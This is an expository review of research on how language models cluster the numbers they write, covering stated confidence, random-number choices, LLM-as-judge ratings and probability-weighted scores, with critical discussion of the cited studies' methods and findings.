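The habit weakened but did not disappear. On the scale from 0 to 100, Gemini answered 100, meaning absolute certainty, on 68.4 percent of the questions. When the scale ended at 97, at least 93.8 percent of its answers were multiples of five, so at most 6.2 percent can have been 97. Gemini either moved down to a number such as 95 or kept writing 100, which the researchers would have accepted because they tolerated out-of-range answers. GPT-5-mini behaved similarly when Kim and colleagues set the top of its grading scale at 7.2.

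On the range from 3 to 38, models often gave answers outside the limits. The researchers counted an answer as out of range if it was outside the limits by more than 5 percent of the scale's width, which here means 40 or more at the upper end. This happened in 8.6 percent of GPT-5.2's answers, 18.3 percent of Gemini's and 21.2 percent of Qwen3-30B's. The efficiency ratio also fell, to 0.72 for GPT-5.2 and 0.40 for Qwen3-30B. A model that writes 95 on this scale has presumably gone back to using percentages, but the published tables show only how often answers were out of range, not which numbers the models wrote.

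Dai and Wang conclude from these results that models treat numbers mainly as words and make little use of their meaning as limits of a scale. That conclusion is too strong for GPT-5.2, which stayed within the tolerance in more than nine out of ten answers even on the hardest range. It also fits poorly with a side experiment in which the researchers reversed the labels, so that the lowest number meant certainty and the highest meant no confidence. GPT-5.2's ratio on MMLU fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. If the model had favored 95 regardless of its meaning, it would have kept writing 95 for answers it was sure of, and the separation would have collapsed. A better description is that GPT-5.2 finds roughly the right region of the scale and then usually writes a round number there.

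### Evidence from other studies

No independent study seems to have repeated these scale changes for stated confidence. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) restates the findings about three dominant values and the advantage of 0–20 but adds no new data on either.

The closest independent check is a preregistered study by Cacioli (2026), *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*. Cacioli asked seven post-trained models with three to nine billion parameters 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100, again with greedy decoding. On average, 91.7 percent of the answers came with a confidence of 95 or more, ranging from 72.4 to 96.8 percent across models. Two of the models never gave a confidence below 50.

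These models' ratings are even more concentrated at the top of the scale than those of the larger ones. Cacioli counted all values from 95 upwards together, so a model that spread its answers evenly over the whole numbers from 95 to 100 would have looked the same in his results. His study therefore confirms the concentration near the top but does not test the preference for round numbers. He also notes that another group found graded confidence in the larger Gemma 3 27B, so the pattern in small models may not hold for all models.

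Cacioli tried to get around the problem by replacing numbers with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but the results don't show whether words would produce less clustering than numbers. Five of the seven models' accuracy on the trivia questions fell to between 0.2 and 4.2 percent, and the other two often gave responses that his software could not read. The prompt told the models to classify their confidence without reasoning or explanation, which may have kept them from answering the questions at all.

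Cacioli's data show that the few lower numbers were not random. When he averaged the seven models' confidence on each question, the averages tracked the difficulty of the questions, with a rank correlation of 0.50. He takes this as a sign that the models hold information about difficulty that their stated numbers don't reflect. But he calculated the correlation from those stated numbers, so some of that information must have reached the output. Each model's numbers reflected it in only a small share of answers, and it became visible after averaging.

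Other studies disagree about how well stated confidence predicts accuracy. The AUROC (where 0.5 means no separation) ranged from 0.527 to 0.683 in Cacioli's study, while Dai and Wang report 0.74 to 0.88 for their larger models, including the impossible figure for Gemini. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.04 between stated confidence and accuracy before any special training. After training, confidence read out by a linear probe correlated with accuracy at 0.73. Both the training and the way of reading the confidence changed, so the improvement cannot be credited to either one alone.

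Models also favor a value at the bottom of the scale. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that models from different families give high confidence to wrong answers, but almost always give confidence near zero when they say they don't know or refuse to answer. In those cases, the number mostly repeats what the model has already said in words. On mixed sets of questions, this pattern could leave the middle of the scale nearly empty for a reason that has little to do with round numbers.

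### Temperature and token probabilities

Greedy decoding alone could in principle cause the clustering, if a model gave 93, 94, 95 and 96 nearly equal probabilities but always made 95 slightly more likely than the others.

Dai and Wang's temperature test makes it unlikely that greedy decoding explains most of the roundness. Over many questions, the share of round answers at temperature 1 estimates how much probability the model assigns to round numbers. On MMLU, multiples of five made up 94.2 percent of GPT-5.2's answers at temperature 0 and 88.1 percent at temperature 1. For Llama 4 Maverick, the share fell from 88.7 to 81.4 percent. Greedy decoding therefore accounts for only about six or seven percentage points of the round answers.

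The researchers also looked at the probabilities directly in two open models. Multiples of five received 92.4 percent of the probability on the five most likely tokens in one model and 94.1 percent in the other. The preference for round numbers is therefore present in the output distribution before any decoding rule is applied.

Decoding may still discard finer differences among the round numbers, such as whether 90 or 100 is the second most likely number when a model writes 95. The total probability on multiples of five can be the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to tell whether such differences exist or whether they correlate with the correctness of the answers.

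### Pretraining or post-training

Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to pretraining, where tokens such as 90, 95 and 100 are presumably more frequent than neighbouring numbers. As evidence, they report that the preference for round numbers in the token probabilities correlates strongly with the same preference in the answers (0.93 and 0.91 in the two open models).

The correlation provides very little evidence about pretraining, because the two quantities are nearly the same. Under greedy decoding, a distribution weighted towards multiples of five will almost always produce a multiple of five. The correlation would be just as high if post-training had created the preference. The researchers did not count numbers in a training corpus or test models before post-training.

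Base models can be hard to test. Cacioli included the base version of Llama 3 8B in his study, but it stated no confidence when he gave it questions to continue, so he dropped the hypothesis that depended on that model.

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) examines which training texts influence the confidence a model states. The researchers worked mainly with OLMo, a family of models whose training texts are public. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the number the model gave. They then estimated each text's influence by comparing gradients, which describe how training on a text would change the network's weights. A text counts as influential if training on it would change the weights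 in a similar way to training on the model's confidence statement.

The researchers paired every text about the question with every text about confidence. They then divided the number of pairs in which the text about the question had more influence by the number in which the text about confidence did. A ratio above 1 means that texts about the question were more influential overall. The ratio was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for the older OLMo-7B, but only 0.78 for OLMo2-13B. The largest model's confidence therefore seems to depend more on texts that mention confidence or probability than on texts about the question. Later stages of post-training changed the ratios but generally did not move them across 1, which Xia and colleagues take as a hint that pretraining matters more.

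Among these studies, this analysis comes closest to linking stated confidence with particular training texts, but it doesn't explain why the model produces a particular number. When Xia and colleagues repeated the calculation without the model's stated number, the ratio fell only from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. They present this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that the result barely depends on whether the model wrote 0.95 or 0.6. The retrieval step matches words, so it can miss relevant texts that are phrased differently.

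The evidence that post-training causes high confidence is stronger. Developers often train a reward model on human preferences between answers and then use its rewards to train the language model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached random confidence scores to answers and found that all the reward models it tested tended to give higher rewards to answers with high confidence scores, to varying degrees. Training with such a reward model would teach a language model to state high confidence whether or not its answer was right.

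A similar shift appears in how models express confidence in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families preferred expressions of doubt such as "I think", while versions trained on human feedback preferred expressions of certainty.

These results can explain why stated confidence is near the top of the scale, but not why GPT-5.2's and Qwen3-235B's ratings cluster at 95. A reward model that always gave higher scores to higher stated confidence would score 96 above 95, and 100 above both.

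## Picking a number at random

When a user asks a model for a random number, the model has nothing to rate, and every number in the range is equally correct. Any preferred value must therefore come from the model and the wording of the request. If the answers still cluster, clustering doesn't require an internal judgment with only a few levels.

When language models are asked to pick a random number, their answers cluster at a few values. In *LLMs have favorites numbers*, an informal experiment from April 2024, three models picked a number from 0 to 100 at temperatures from 0 to 1. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured 47, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku 42 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro 72. These models are now outdated, and their favourites were not stable even then, since a test from October 2023 had found that GPT-3.5 favoured 42. The broader pattern has lasted better than the specific favourites.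 Numbers ending in 7 were popular, while single digits, repeated digits such as 33 and multiples of five were rare.

### Newer models

In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) tested six later models, including Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o mini and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model picked a number 100 times for every combination of three ranges, seven languages and six temperatures from 0.1 to 2, for a total of 75,600 calls. When the range was 1 to 10, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Microsoft's Phi-4 chose 7 about 80 percent of the time. When it was 1 to 100, the most common choices were 37, 47 and 73.

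Raising the temperature did not reliably make the answers more varied. At a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 still answered 7 in all 100 English calls, though in only 34 of the Japanese ones. Reasoning also made little difference. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included options such as rolling dice, using the current time or running a Python function, and sometimes went through about 40 candidates. Its final answer often differed from the number its reasoning had arrived at. Its answers were somewhat more varied than most models' but still far from random.

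Sampled answers mix the model's output distribution with the effects of decoding. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, avoided this by calculating the probability of every number directly:

P(n) = Σᵥ [ Πᵢ P(vᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens of v) ] × P(stop | prompt, v)

Here v is a way of spelling the number n in tokens, with or without a leading space. The product is the probability that the model writes that spelling, and the last factor is the probability that it then stops. Without that factor, the probability of 1 would include that of every answer beginning with a 1, such as 17.

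Ansari applied this to 18 families of open models with up to eight billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3 from 2025. The table shows which number was most often the favourite at temperature 1. The counts cover 16 base models and 33 combinations of a post-trained model and a prompt format.

| Range | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 (13 of 16) | 3 (30 of 33) |
| 1–10 | 7 (11 of 16) | 7 (28 of 33) |
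| 1–20 | 15 (5 of 16) | 14 (12 of 33) |
| 1–30 | 17 (6 of 16) | 17 (14 of 33) |
| 1–100 | 50 (4 of 16) | 42 (13 of 33) |

Some preferences are extreme. On the range from 1 to 30, the post-trained Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of 99.96 percent. To compare whole distributions, Ansari used the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely. The median for post-trained models on this range was 0.74, and the maximum possible was 0.97.

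Decoding added little to this concentration, which is already in the output distribution. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, for example by keeping only the most likely ones that together hold 95 percent of the probability. At temperature 1, this rule increased the distance by a median of only 0.035.

The evidence for the largest models of 2026 is less direct because it doesn't involve choosing numbers. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) had models choose between strictly equivalent options in 45 text tasks. Claude 4.6 in English and Kimi K2.5 in Chinese systematically chose by the options' position or alphabetical order, and other models did so to varying degrees. These results suggest that arbitrary choices remain predictable in newer models.

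### Opposite habits with round numbers

Models favour round numbers when they grade texts or state their confidence, but avoid them when they pick random numbers. When picking from 1 to 100, the post-trained models in Ansari's study gave almost no probability to multiples of ten. They gave the other multiples of five, such as 35 and 85, a combined median probability of about 1.6 percent, whereas an even spread would give them 10 percent.

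GPT-3.5 Turbo was one of the two models whose ratings clustered at round numbers in Stureborg and colleagues' study, but it favoured 47 when asked to pick a number at random.

A fixed preference for certain tokens cannot explain both a model's usual scores and its usual random numbers. If a network added the same bonus to the logit of "90" whatever the prompt, 90 would be more likely both as a score and as a random number. Such a bonus may exist, but the prompt's effect must be large enough to outweigh it in at least one of the two tasks.

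Small changes to the request can also change which number a model favours. 17 is a valid answer on the ranges 1–20, 1–30 and 1–100, but it was the leading favourite only on 1–30. Wording matters even when the range is fixed. Ansari found that Qwen3-8B gave 17 a probability of at least 95 percent on 1–30. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) used other wordings and let the same model write its own lead-in to the number. The model then split its probability between 15 (53 percent) and 17 (47 percent).

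Huang and Liu also changed the preference by editing the network's internal activations. On the range from 1 to 40, Qwen3-4B picked 17 in only 2 percent of its sampled answers, although 17 dominated on 1–30. When the researchers set the activation of one selected neuron to zero, the share rose to 77 percent. In Qwen3-8B, a similar edit raised it from 15 to 95 percent. None of 100 randomly chosen neurons raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.003. The selected neuron's activation therefore normally suppresses 17 on the longer range. This doesn't mean that the neuron stores the preference, and Huang and Liu don't establish where it comes from.

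Another of their edits shows how a gradual internal change can make the output jump. They increased one activation just before Qwen3-4B began its answer and removed the edit before the model processed the first digit it had written. The model still wrote "1" but followed it with a 5 instead of a 7. On another prompt, the same kind of edit shifted the probabilities in the expected direction, but every answer remained 17, so the answers alone would not have revealed the change.

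Human habits may explain why the prompt matters so much. People round when they give scores or estimates, but they avoid round numbers when they want to seem random. Coronado-Blázquez cites an informal online poll of 200,000 people in which multiples of ten were the least popular choices between 1 and 100. Ansari summarises older research by Kubovy and Psotka, in which 28.4 percent of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people want their answer to seem spontaneous, so they rule out the ends of the range, the midpoint, even numbers and multiples of three.

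A model that had learned how people use numbers in each situation would show both habits. A model that merely copied how often each number occurs in text would behave differently. As Coronado-Blázquez points out, it should often pick 1, the most common leading digit in ordinary data, and the models hardly ever did. (Gemini 2.0, which favoured 1 on the shortest range when asked in Japanese, was an exception.)

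If the models learned these habits in pretraining, however, base models should already avoid round numbers when picking at random. Ansari's did not.

### What post-training changes

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The post-trained versions were Meta's own and three made with Tulu 3, a recipe that trains first on example answers, then on preferences and rewards. They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each.

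The base models spread their answers much more evenly than the post-trained models, which strongly favoured 7. The chi-squared statistic, which grows as the counts move away from an even spread, was about ten times larger or more for the post-trained models. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, so the preference may begin in pretraining and grow afterwards.

Ansari's larger comparison covers 15 pairs of base and post-trained models. In every pair, the post-trained model's choices were less uniform than the base model's. The next table shows how post-training changed the probability of certain numbers in the range from 1 to 100. The values are medians, and a value of 1 means the numbers were as likely as they would be in an even spread.

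| Numbers | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 100 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Multiples of ten from 10 to 90 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of five | 1.10 | 0.16 |

Base models already avoided the ends of the range to some extent, and post-training made this almost total. Models avoided round numbers only after post-training. However, Ansari could not use the same prompt for both groups. The base models continued a list with two worked examples, while the post-trained models answered a chat request. A base model may not treat such a list as a person picking numbers, and it might avoid round numbers if the surrounding text suggested that a person was choosing.

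The near-even spread in base models also doesn't show that they understand randomness, because a model with no information about which number comes next would produce the same distribution.

#### How the distribution could narrow

Post-training can narrow a distribution even if nobody sets out to teach a favourite number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer n is proportional to:

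p_old(n) × exp(r(n) / β)

Here r(n) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If every number earned the same reward, the distribution would not change. A small but consistent difference in reward can change it greatly when β is small.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that such a difference comes from the annotators who compare answers for training, who systematically prefer familiar text. They call this preference typicality bias and report finding it in preference datasets. If we assume for simplicity that familiarity adds α × log p_old(n) to the reward, the new distribution is proportional to p_old(n) raised to the power 1 + α/β.

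For example, a base model might give 7 a probability of 14.5 percent and nine other numbers 9.5 percent each. If the power is 5, the probability of 7 rises to about 48 percent, and if the power is 10, to about 88 percent. Sampling at a very low temperature would strengthen the preference in the same way.

This explanation fits the range from 1 to 10, where 7 leads both before and after post-training. It fits longer ranges poorly. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so the favourite should stay the same, but on the range from 1 to 30 it did so in only three of Ansari's 15 pairs. Gemma 3 4B gave 17 slightly less than an even share before post-training and nearly all the probability afterwards. In Qwen3-1.7B, 17 was the favourite before post-training, at 17.8 percent, and fell to 0.04 percent afterwards. The different prompts also weaken this test, since a base model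 might already favour another number in a chat. Still, typicality bias in this simple form is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Ansari suggests that the post-training data contains human habits of choosing numbers. If the example conversations include requests for a random number and the answers are 42 or 73, the model could learn to copy them. Ansari says this cannot be checked because none of the models' post-training data is public. But one of the models is OLMo 2, whose developers publish their training texts, so it should be possible to search those texts for such requests.

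Training on preferences seems to narrow answers more than training on examples. Among West and Potts's post-trained models, the one trained only on examples gave answers closest to uniform. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu with a similar result for text. In that work, training on examples preserved diversity, and direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reduced it.

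Post-trained models can still produce the other numbers. When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in one answer, three of the four post-trained 70-billion-parameter models spread them more evenly than the base model did. The sequences still weren't random, because the models avoided repeating a number, and a random sequence of ten would typically contain about three repeats. Zhang and colleagues recover variety in a similar way, by asking the model to write out several answers with their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as simply asking for many answers at once.

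#### Whether this carries over to ratings

Neither West and Potts nor Ansari tested ratings, and the evidence for typicality bias concerns which texts people prefer. Sato and colleagues compared ratings directly and found that scores from post-trained models often concentrated around 8. For translations from Nepali and Sinhala, however, the concentration fell after post-training in three of the four models. Sato and colleagues suggest that these languages are rare in post-training data, which would fit an effect learned from that data. This is only weak evidence, because translation quality also differed between languages.

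Post-training can also change what a model writes without changing its judgments in the same way. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges. A score is written text as well as the result of a judgment, so post-training could narrow the set of scores a model writes while leaving finer distinctions in its judgments intact.

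### Correcting ratings with random numbers

If the same preferences affect random numbers and ratings, the random numbers should help to correct the ratings. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tested this with five open judge models. They began with 100 paraphrases of a request for a random integer on the rating scale and kept the ten that were least surprising to the model. For each, they read the probability of every allowed number, rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and averaged them over the ten prompts. The result, P_random(y), describes the model's preference for each number y. They then calculated a correction:

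B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y)

U(y) is the probability of y when every value is equally likely. When the model rated a text, the researchers added λ × B(y) to the logit of each score. They used a separate set of texts with human scores to choose λ, the strength of the correction, between 0.1 and 1. The final rating was the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

On a five-point scale, U(y) is 0.2. If a model picks 4 as a random number 40 percent of the time, a correction with λ = 1 halves the weight of 4 relative to a number it picks 20 percent of the time. In a second version, the researchers put the description of the rating task before the request for a random number. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores. It includes contextual calibration, an existing method that measures a model's preferences by having it rate an empty input such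 as "N/A".

| Task | Uncorrected | Random number | Random number with task | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of sentences | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Relatedness of sentences | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.628 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Helpfulness of answers | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.156 |

The largest gain, on sentence similarity, comes mostly from Llama 3.1 8B, which improved from 0.075 to 0.470 with the task description included. The other four models gained about 0.02 on average. On relatedness, three of the five models changed by 0.002 or less.

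These results support only a partial link between the two kinds of preference. The task description considerably changed the measured preferences and improved the correction on three of the four tasks, so a model does not have one set of favourite numbers for all purposes. Contextual calibration, which does not involve requesting a random number, did better on relatedness and helpfulness. Much of the benefit may therefore come from measuring the model's preferences within the rating task, whether or not the prompt mentions randomness.

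Helpfulness was the task where the judges overused 3 despite showing little preference for it as a random number. Asato and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability, but the labels may also contribute. Their prompt reserves a 4 for answers that address the request "perfectly and comprehensively", and describes a 3 as an answer that could be slightly more comprehensive. A judge that rarely rates answers as perfect would give many 3s even if it had no preference for the digit.

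The measurement is also open to doubt because Asato and colleagues rescaled the number probabilities without reporting their original values. A model about to write "Sure" may assign very little total probability to the numbers, and their proportions are then weak evidence of which one it would eventually pick. Ansari excluded such cases. This difference could help explain why Llama 3.1 8B favoured the highest number in Asato and colleagues' test, whereas post-trained models in Ansari's test almost never chose either end of a range.

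Asato and colleagues used only scales with five or six points. On a scale from 1 to 100, their simpler correction could make the clustering worse, because models avoid round numbers when they pick at random. Based on Ansari's median for multiples of five that are not multiples of ten, a correction with λ = 1 would increase the weight of scores such as 85 and 95 about sixfold, relative to a number picked as often as chance predicts.

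## Scoring political texts: the written score and the probabilities behind it

If decoding discards finer distinctions, probability-weighted averages like those of Asato and colleagues should recover some of them. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tried such averages on political texts in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*.

They used three collections: 334 survey answers about immigration, 935 campaign advertisements from the 2008 US Senate elections and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings. The qualities of interest were fear of immigration, negativity towards candidates, and grandstanding, which means making political points instead of seeking information. For earlier studies, online workers had read the texts in pairs and chosen the one that showed more of the quality. Licht and colleagues converted these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

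P(i chosen over j) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(zᵢ) + exp(zⱼ))

Here zᵢ is the position of text i on the underlying scale. A text one unit above another should win about 73 percent of the comparisons between them. The fitted positions make the workers' choices most probable. No worker had to write a number, so human rounding cannot have affected these reference scores.

Five open models from 2024 then scored the texts from 1 to 9. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements a 1 or an 8. On the immigration answers, the most probable scores from both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B clustered at 6, whereas the reference scores had two peaks, symmetrical about the middle of the scale. The models agreed only moderately with one another, sometimes even within the same family, so their clusters can't all reflect the texts.

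Licht and colleagues suspect that training biases models towards certain tokens, and unlike the grading studies, they provide word counts from training data. In Dolma, a large public pretraining corpus, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for 24 or 26 percent. This supports the idea that models learn to favour round numbers from human writing. But the counts cover percentages of every kind, not just ratings, and they can't explain a preference for 6 or 8 on a nine-point scale.

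### The probability-weighted score

Under greedy decoding, the written score is the mode of the output distribution, meaning its most probable value. The probability-weighted score is the mean:

score = Σₖ k × P(k) / Σₖ P(k)

Here k runs over the ratings the scale allows, and P(k) is the probability that the model writes k. The denominator corrects for probability on tokens that aren't ratings. If the ratings together hold only 90 percent of the probability, leaving out the denominator turns an average of 80 into 72.

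The method comes from G-Eval, a grading procedure that Liu and colleagues published in 2023. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model first writes the steps for evaluating a text, and the researcher then reads the probability of each score from 1 to 5. *SAGEval* (2024) adopted the formula to deal with skewed scores and ties. Researchers also use the method on longer scales. For instance, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) takes weighted scores from 0 to 100 from GPT-4o.

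Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the scores of two texts:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 85 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Written score (greedy) | 80 | 80 |
| Weighted score | 79.5 | 83.5 |

The weighted scores are:

A: 0.20 × 70 + 0.50 × 80 + 0.30 × 85 = 79.5

B: 0.45 × 80 + 0.40 × 85 + 0.15 × 90 = 83.5

As with the two essays that both got an 85 in the first example, greedy decoding hides the difference.

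### How decoding produces clusters

Suppose a third text is slightly better than B, so that 0.05 of the probability moves from 80 to 85. Its weighted score is only 0.25 higher than B's, at 83.75, but its written score jumps to 85. A and B have the same written score even though their weighted scores differ by four points. Greedy decoding thus turns a smooth shift in the probabilities into sudden jumps in the written score, and texts of quite different quality can receive the same score.

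Greedy decoding produces clustered scores only if the model's probabilities are uneven. If they formed a smooth hump around 79.5 for A and around 83.5 for B, the written scores would be about 80 and 83 or 84, and scores over many texts would include every number. The written scores skip 81 to 84 because the model gives those numbers almost no probability.

This is also why sampling removes only part of the clustering. If a model scored equal numbers of texts like A and B by sampling at temperature 1, it would write 70 for 10 percent of them, 80 for 47.5 percent, 85 for 35 percent and 90 for 7.5 percent. There would be four different scores instead of one, but all would still be multiples of five. Real models behave similarly. In Dai and Wang's temperature test on stated confidence, sampling barely reduced the share of round numbers.

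Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured these peaks in GPT-4o. The model wrote a short explanation and then gave a score from 1 to 99. On average, each multiple of five received 3.6 percent of the probability, while each number one above or below a multiple of five received 0.2 percent. The 19 multiples of five therefore held about two thirds of the probability.

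They also calculated how much probability one would have to add to fill the valleys between the peaks and leave a single hump, as a share of the total after the addition. For GPT-4o on the same questions, this share was practically zero on a nine-point scale and 36 percent on the 99-point scale.

### How much bunching remains after weighting

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by probability, smooths the results only if the model gives significant probability to more than one score. A model that puts 99 percent on 8 and 1 percent on 7 has a weighted score of 7.99, almost the same as the 8 it would write.

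The two Llama models' most probable scores for the immigration answers were about equally concentrated on 6, but Llama 3.3 70B gave those scores much higher probabilities. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, therefore spread out the smaller model's scores far more than the larger model's. When the prompt included five scored examples, the larger model's weighted scores for the advertisements still bunched around 0, 0.9 and 1, on a scale that Licht and colleagues had converted to run from 0 to 1.

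The next table compares the weighted scores with the human reference scores when the prompt had no examples. The first figure is the rank correlation. The second is the root mean squared error, which is a typical distance between the two scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with extra weight given to large differences.

| Model | Fear of immigration | Negativity of advertisements | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
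| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 / 0.18 | 0.82 / 0.24 | 0.57 / 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 / 0.30 | 0.89 / 0.29 | 0.55 / 0.26 |

The larger model ordered the texts better in two of the three collections, but its error was larger in all three. Rank correlation can be high even when scores are severely bunched. A rater using only two scores, one for the lower half of the texts and one for the upper half, could still reach 0.87. Licht and colleagues attribute the larger model's errors on the advertisements to its bunched scores and recommend checking the error whenever the distances between texts matter.

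However, the smaller model's advantage wasn't stable. Adding five examples raised its error on grandstanding from 0.16 to 0.39, even though it ordered the texts slightly better. The error evidently depends on things other than bunching, such as whether the scores are all too high.

### Whether the average recovers real distinctions

The decimals in a weighted score may be meaningless, so the score needs to be checked against outside evidence. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested four judge models from 2024 on pairs of answers for which people had already identified the better one. They compared verdicts based on the mode with verdicts based on the mean of the same probabilities. A judge earned one point for favouring the better answer and half a point for a tie.

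The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. These cover four models, five sets of questions and three ways of asking, each with and without a written explanation, so they overlap heavily and are not independent tests. When the models scored one answer at a time without an explanation, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0 to 88.0 percent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

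On a scale from 1 to 9, the most probable score was the same for both answers in 17 percent of GPT-4o's pairs and 35 percent of Llama's. Within those tied pairs, the probability-weighted mean score was 72 percent accurate for GPT-4o and 69 percent for Llama, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This shows more clearly than the overall results that the output distributions contained information about quality that greedy decoding discards.

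Lengthening the scale from nine possible scores to 99 raised GPT-4o's share of tied pairs from 17 to 20 percent, as expected from a model that mostly writes multiples of five. Llama's share fell from 35 to 24 percent. When the researchers instead rounded each mean to the nearest whole number on the longer scale, only 3 percent of GPT-4o's pairs and 7 percent of Llama's were ties.

However, the information in the weighted average is not necessarily a finer grade. A model that gives 70 and 90 equal probability has the same average as one that puts all its probability on 80, but the first may be uncertain between two verdicts. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the spread of GPT-4o's scores correlated only weakly (0.21 to 0.24) with how much people disagreed about the same pairs. A network with only a few internal levels could also produce smoothly varying averages if its uncertainty about which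 level applies varied.

#### TrustJudge

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) examines contradictions within a single judge model. The model scores answers on a hundred-point scale, and the scores are averaged by probability and converted to the original five-point scale. A pair of answers counts as a conflict if the scores and a direct comparison by the same model disagree about which answer is better, or if only one of them gives a tie.

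With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, written scores conflicted with the direct comparisons in 23.32 percent of pairs, and TrustJudge scores did so in 14.89 percent. Most of the improvement comes from weighting by probability, because a G-Eval average alone reduced conflicts to 15.77 percent. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rates were 27.95 percent for written scores, 22.60 percent for TrustJudge scores and 23.18 percent for the G-Eval average.

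These figures are weaker evidence of recovered information than they seem. Two equal scores count as a conflict whenever one item wins the direct comparison, and scores with decimals are rarely equal. Adding a tiny random number to every score would resolve about half of these ties correctly by chance. Wang, Zhang and Choi's result for tied pairs avoids this problem because it can be compared with the 50 percent that random tie-breaking would give.

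As printed, the formula in *TrustJudge* applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves, which would push every average on a scale from 1 to 100 to between 49.7 and 51.3. This may be a misprint, since the accompanying text refers to logits. It would make little difference to the conflicts, which depend on the order of the scores, but would matter a great deal to anyone using the scores themselves.

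### Comparing texts in pairs and fine-tuning

A researcher can also show the model two texts and ask which has more of the quality, instead of asking for a number. Licht and colleagues did this for the pairs people had judged. They repeated each comparison with the order and labels of the texts swapped, then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the answers. They found that this method measured the qualities better than written scores did.

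They also fine-tuned smaller models, meaning that they trained them further on the human comparisons. They gave each network a final layer that outputs a single decimal number r instead of token probabilities, and trained it to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(higher text) − r(lower text))

The function σ converts the difference between the two texts' scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training therefore raises the score of the text people chose relative to the other. The fine-tuned network never writes a digit, so it can't write some digits more often than others.

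The table shows the rank correlation and error for four approaches. The first two use Qwen 2.5 72B with five examples in the prompt, and the last two use DeBERTa, a much smaller model.

| Approach | Fear of immigration | Negativity of advertisements | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs | 0.84 / 0.16 | 0.87 / 0.19 | 0.56 / 0.19 |
| Weighted scores | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.92 / 0.17 | 0.66 / 0.29 |
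| Fine-tuning on 2,000 pairs | 0.89 / 0.19 | 0.89 / 0.19 | 0.73 / 0.22 |
| Fine-tuning on all available pairs | 0.91 / 0.18 | 0.91 / 0.19 | 0.78 / 0.16 |

Weighted scores ordered the texts better than pairwise comparisons in all three collections, and they need far fewer requests, since even 100 texts form 4,950 pairs. Pairwise comparisons had smaller errors against the reference scores on immigration and grandstanding. This may partly be because the pairwise and reference scores both come from a Bradley–Terry model, so their distributions are likely to have similar shapes.

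Fine-tuning on all the pairs gave the best ordering for immigration and grandstanding. Llama 3.1 8B also improved on immigration, from a correlation of 0.68 with no examples to 0.86 after fine-tuning on just 500 pairs. The same network can evidently support a continuous score, but fine-tuning changes its weights, so the improvement doesn't prove that the network represented fear on a continuous scale beforehand.

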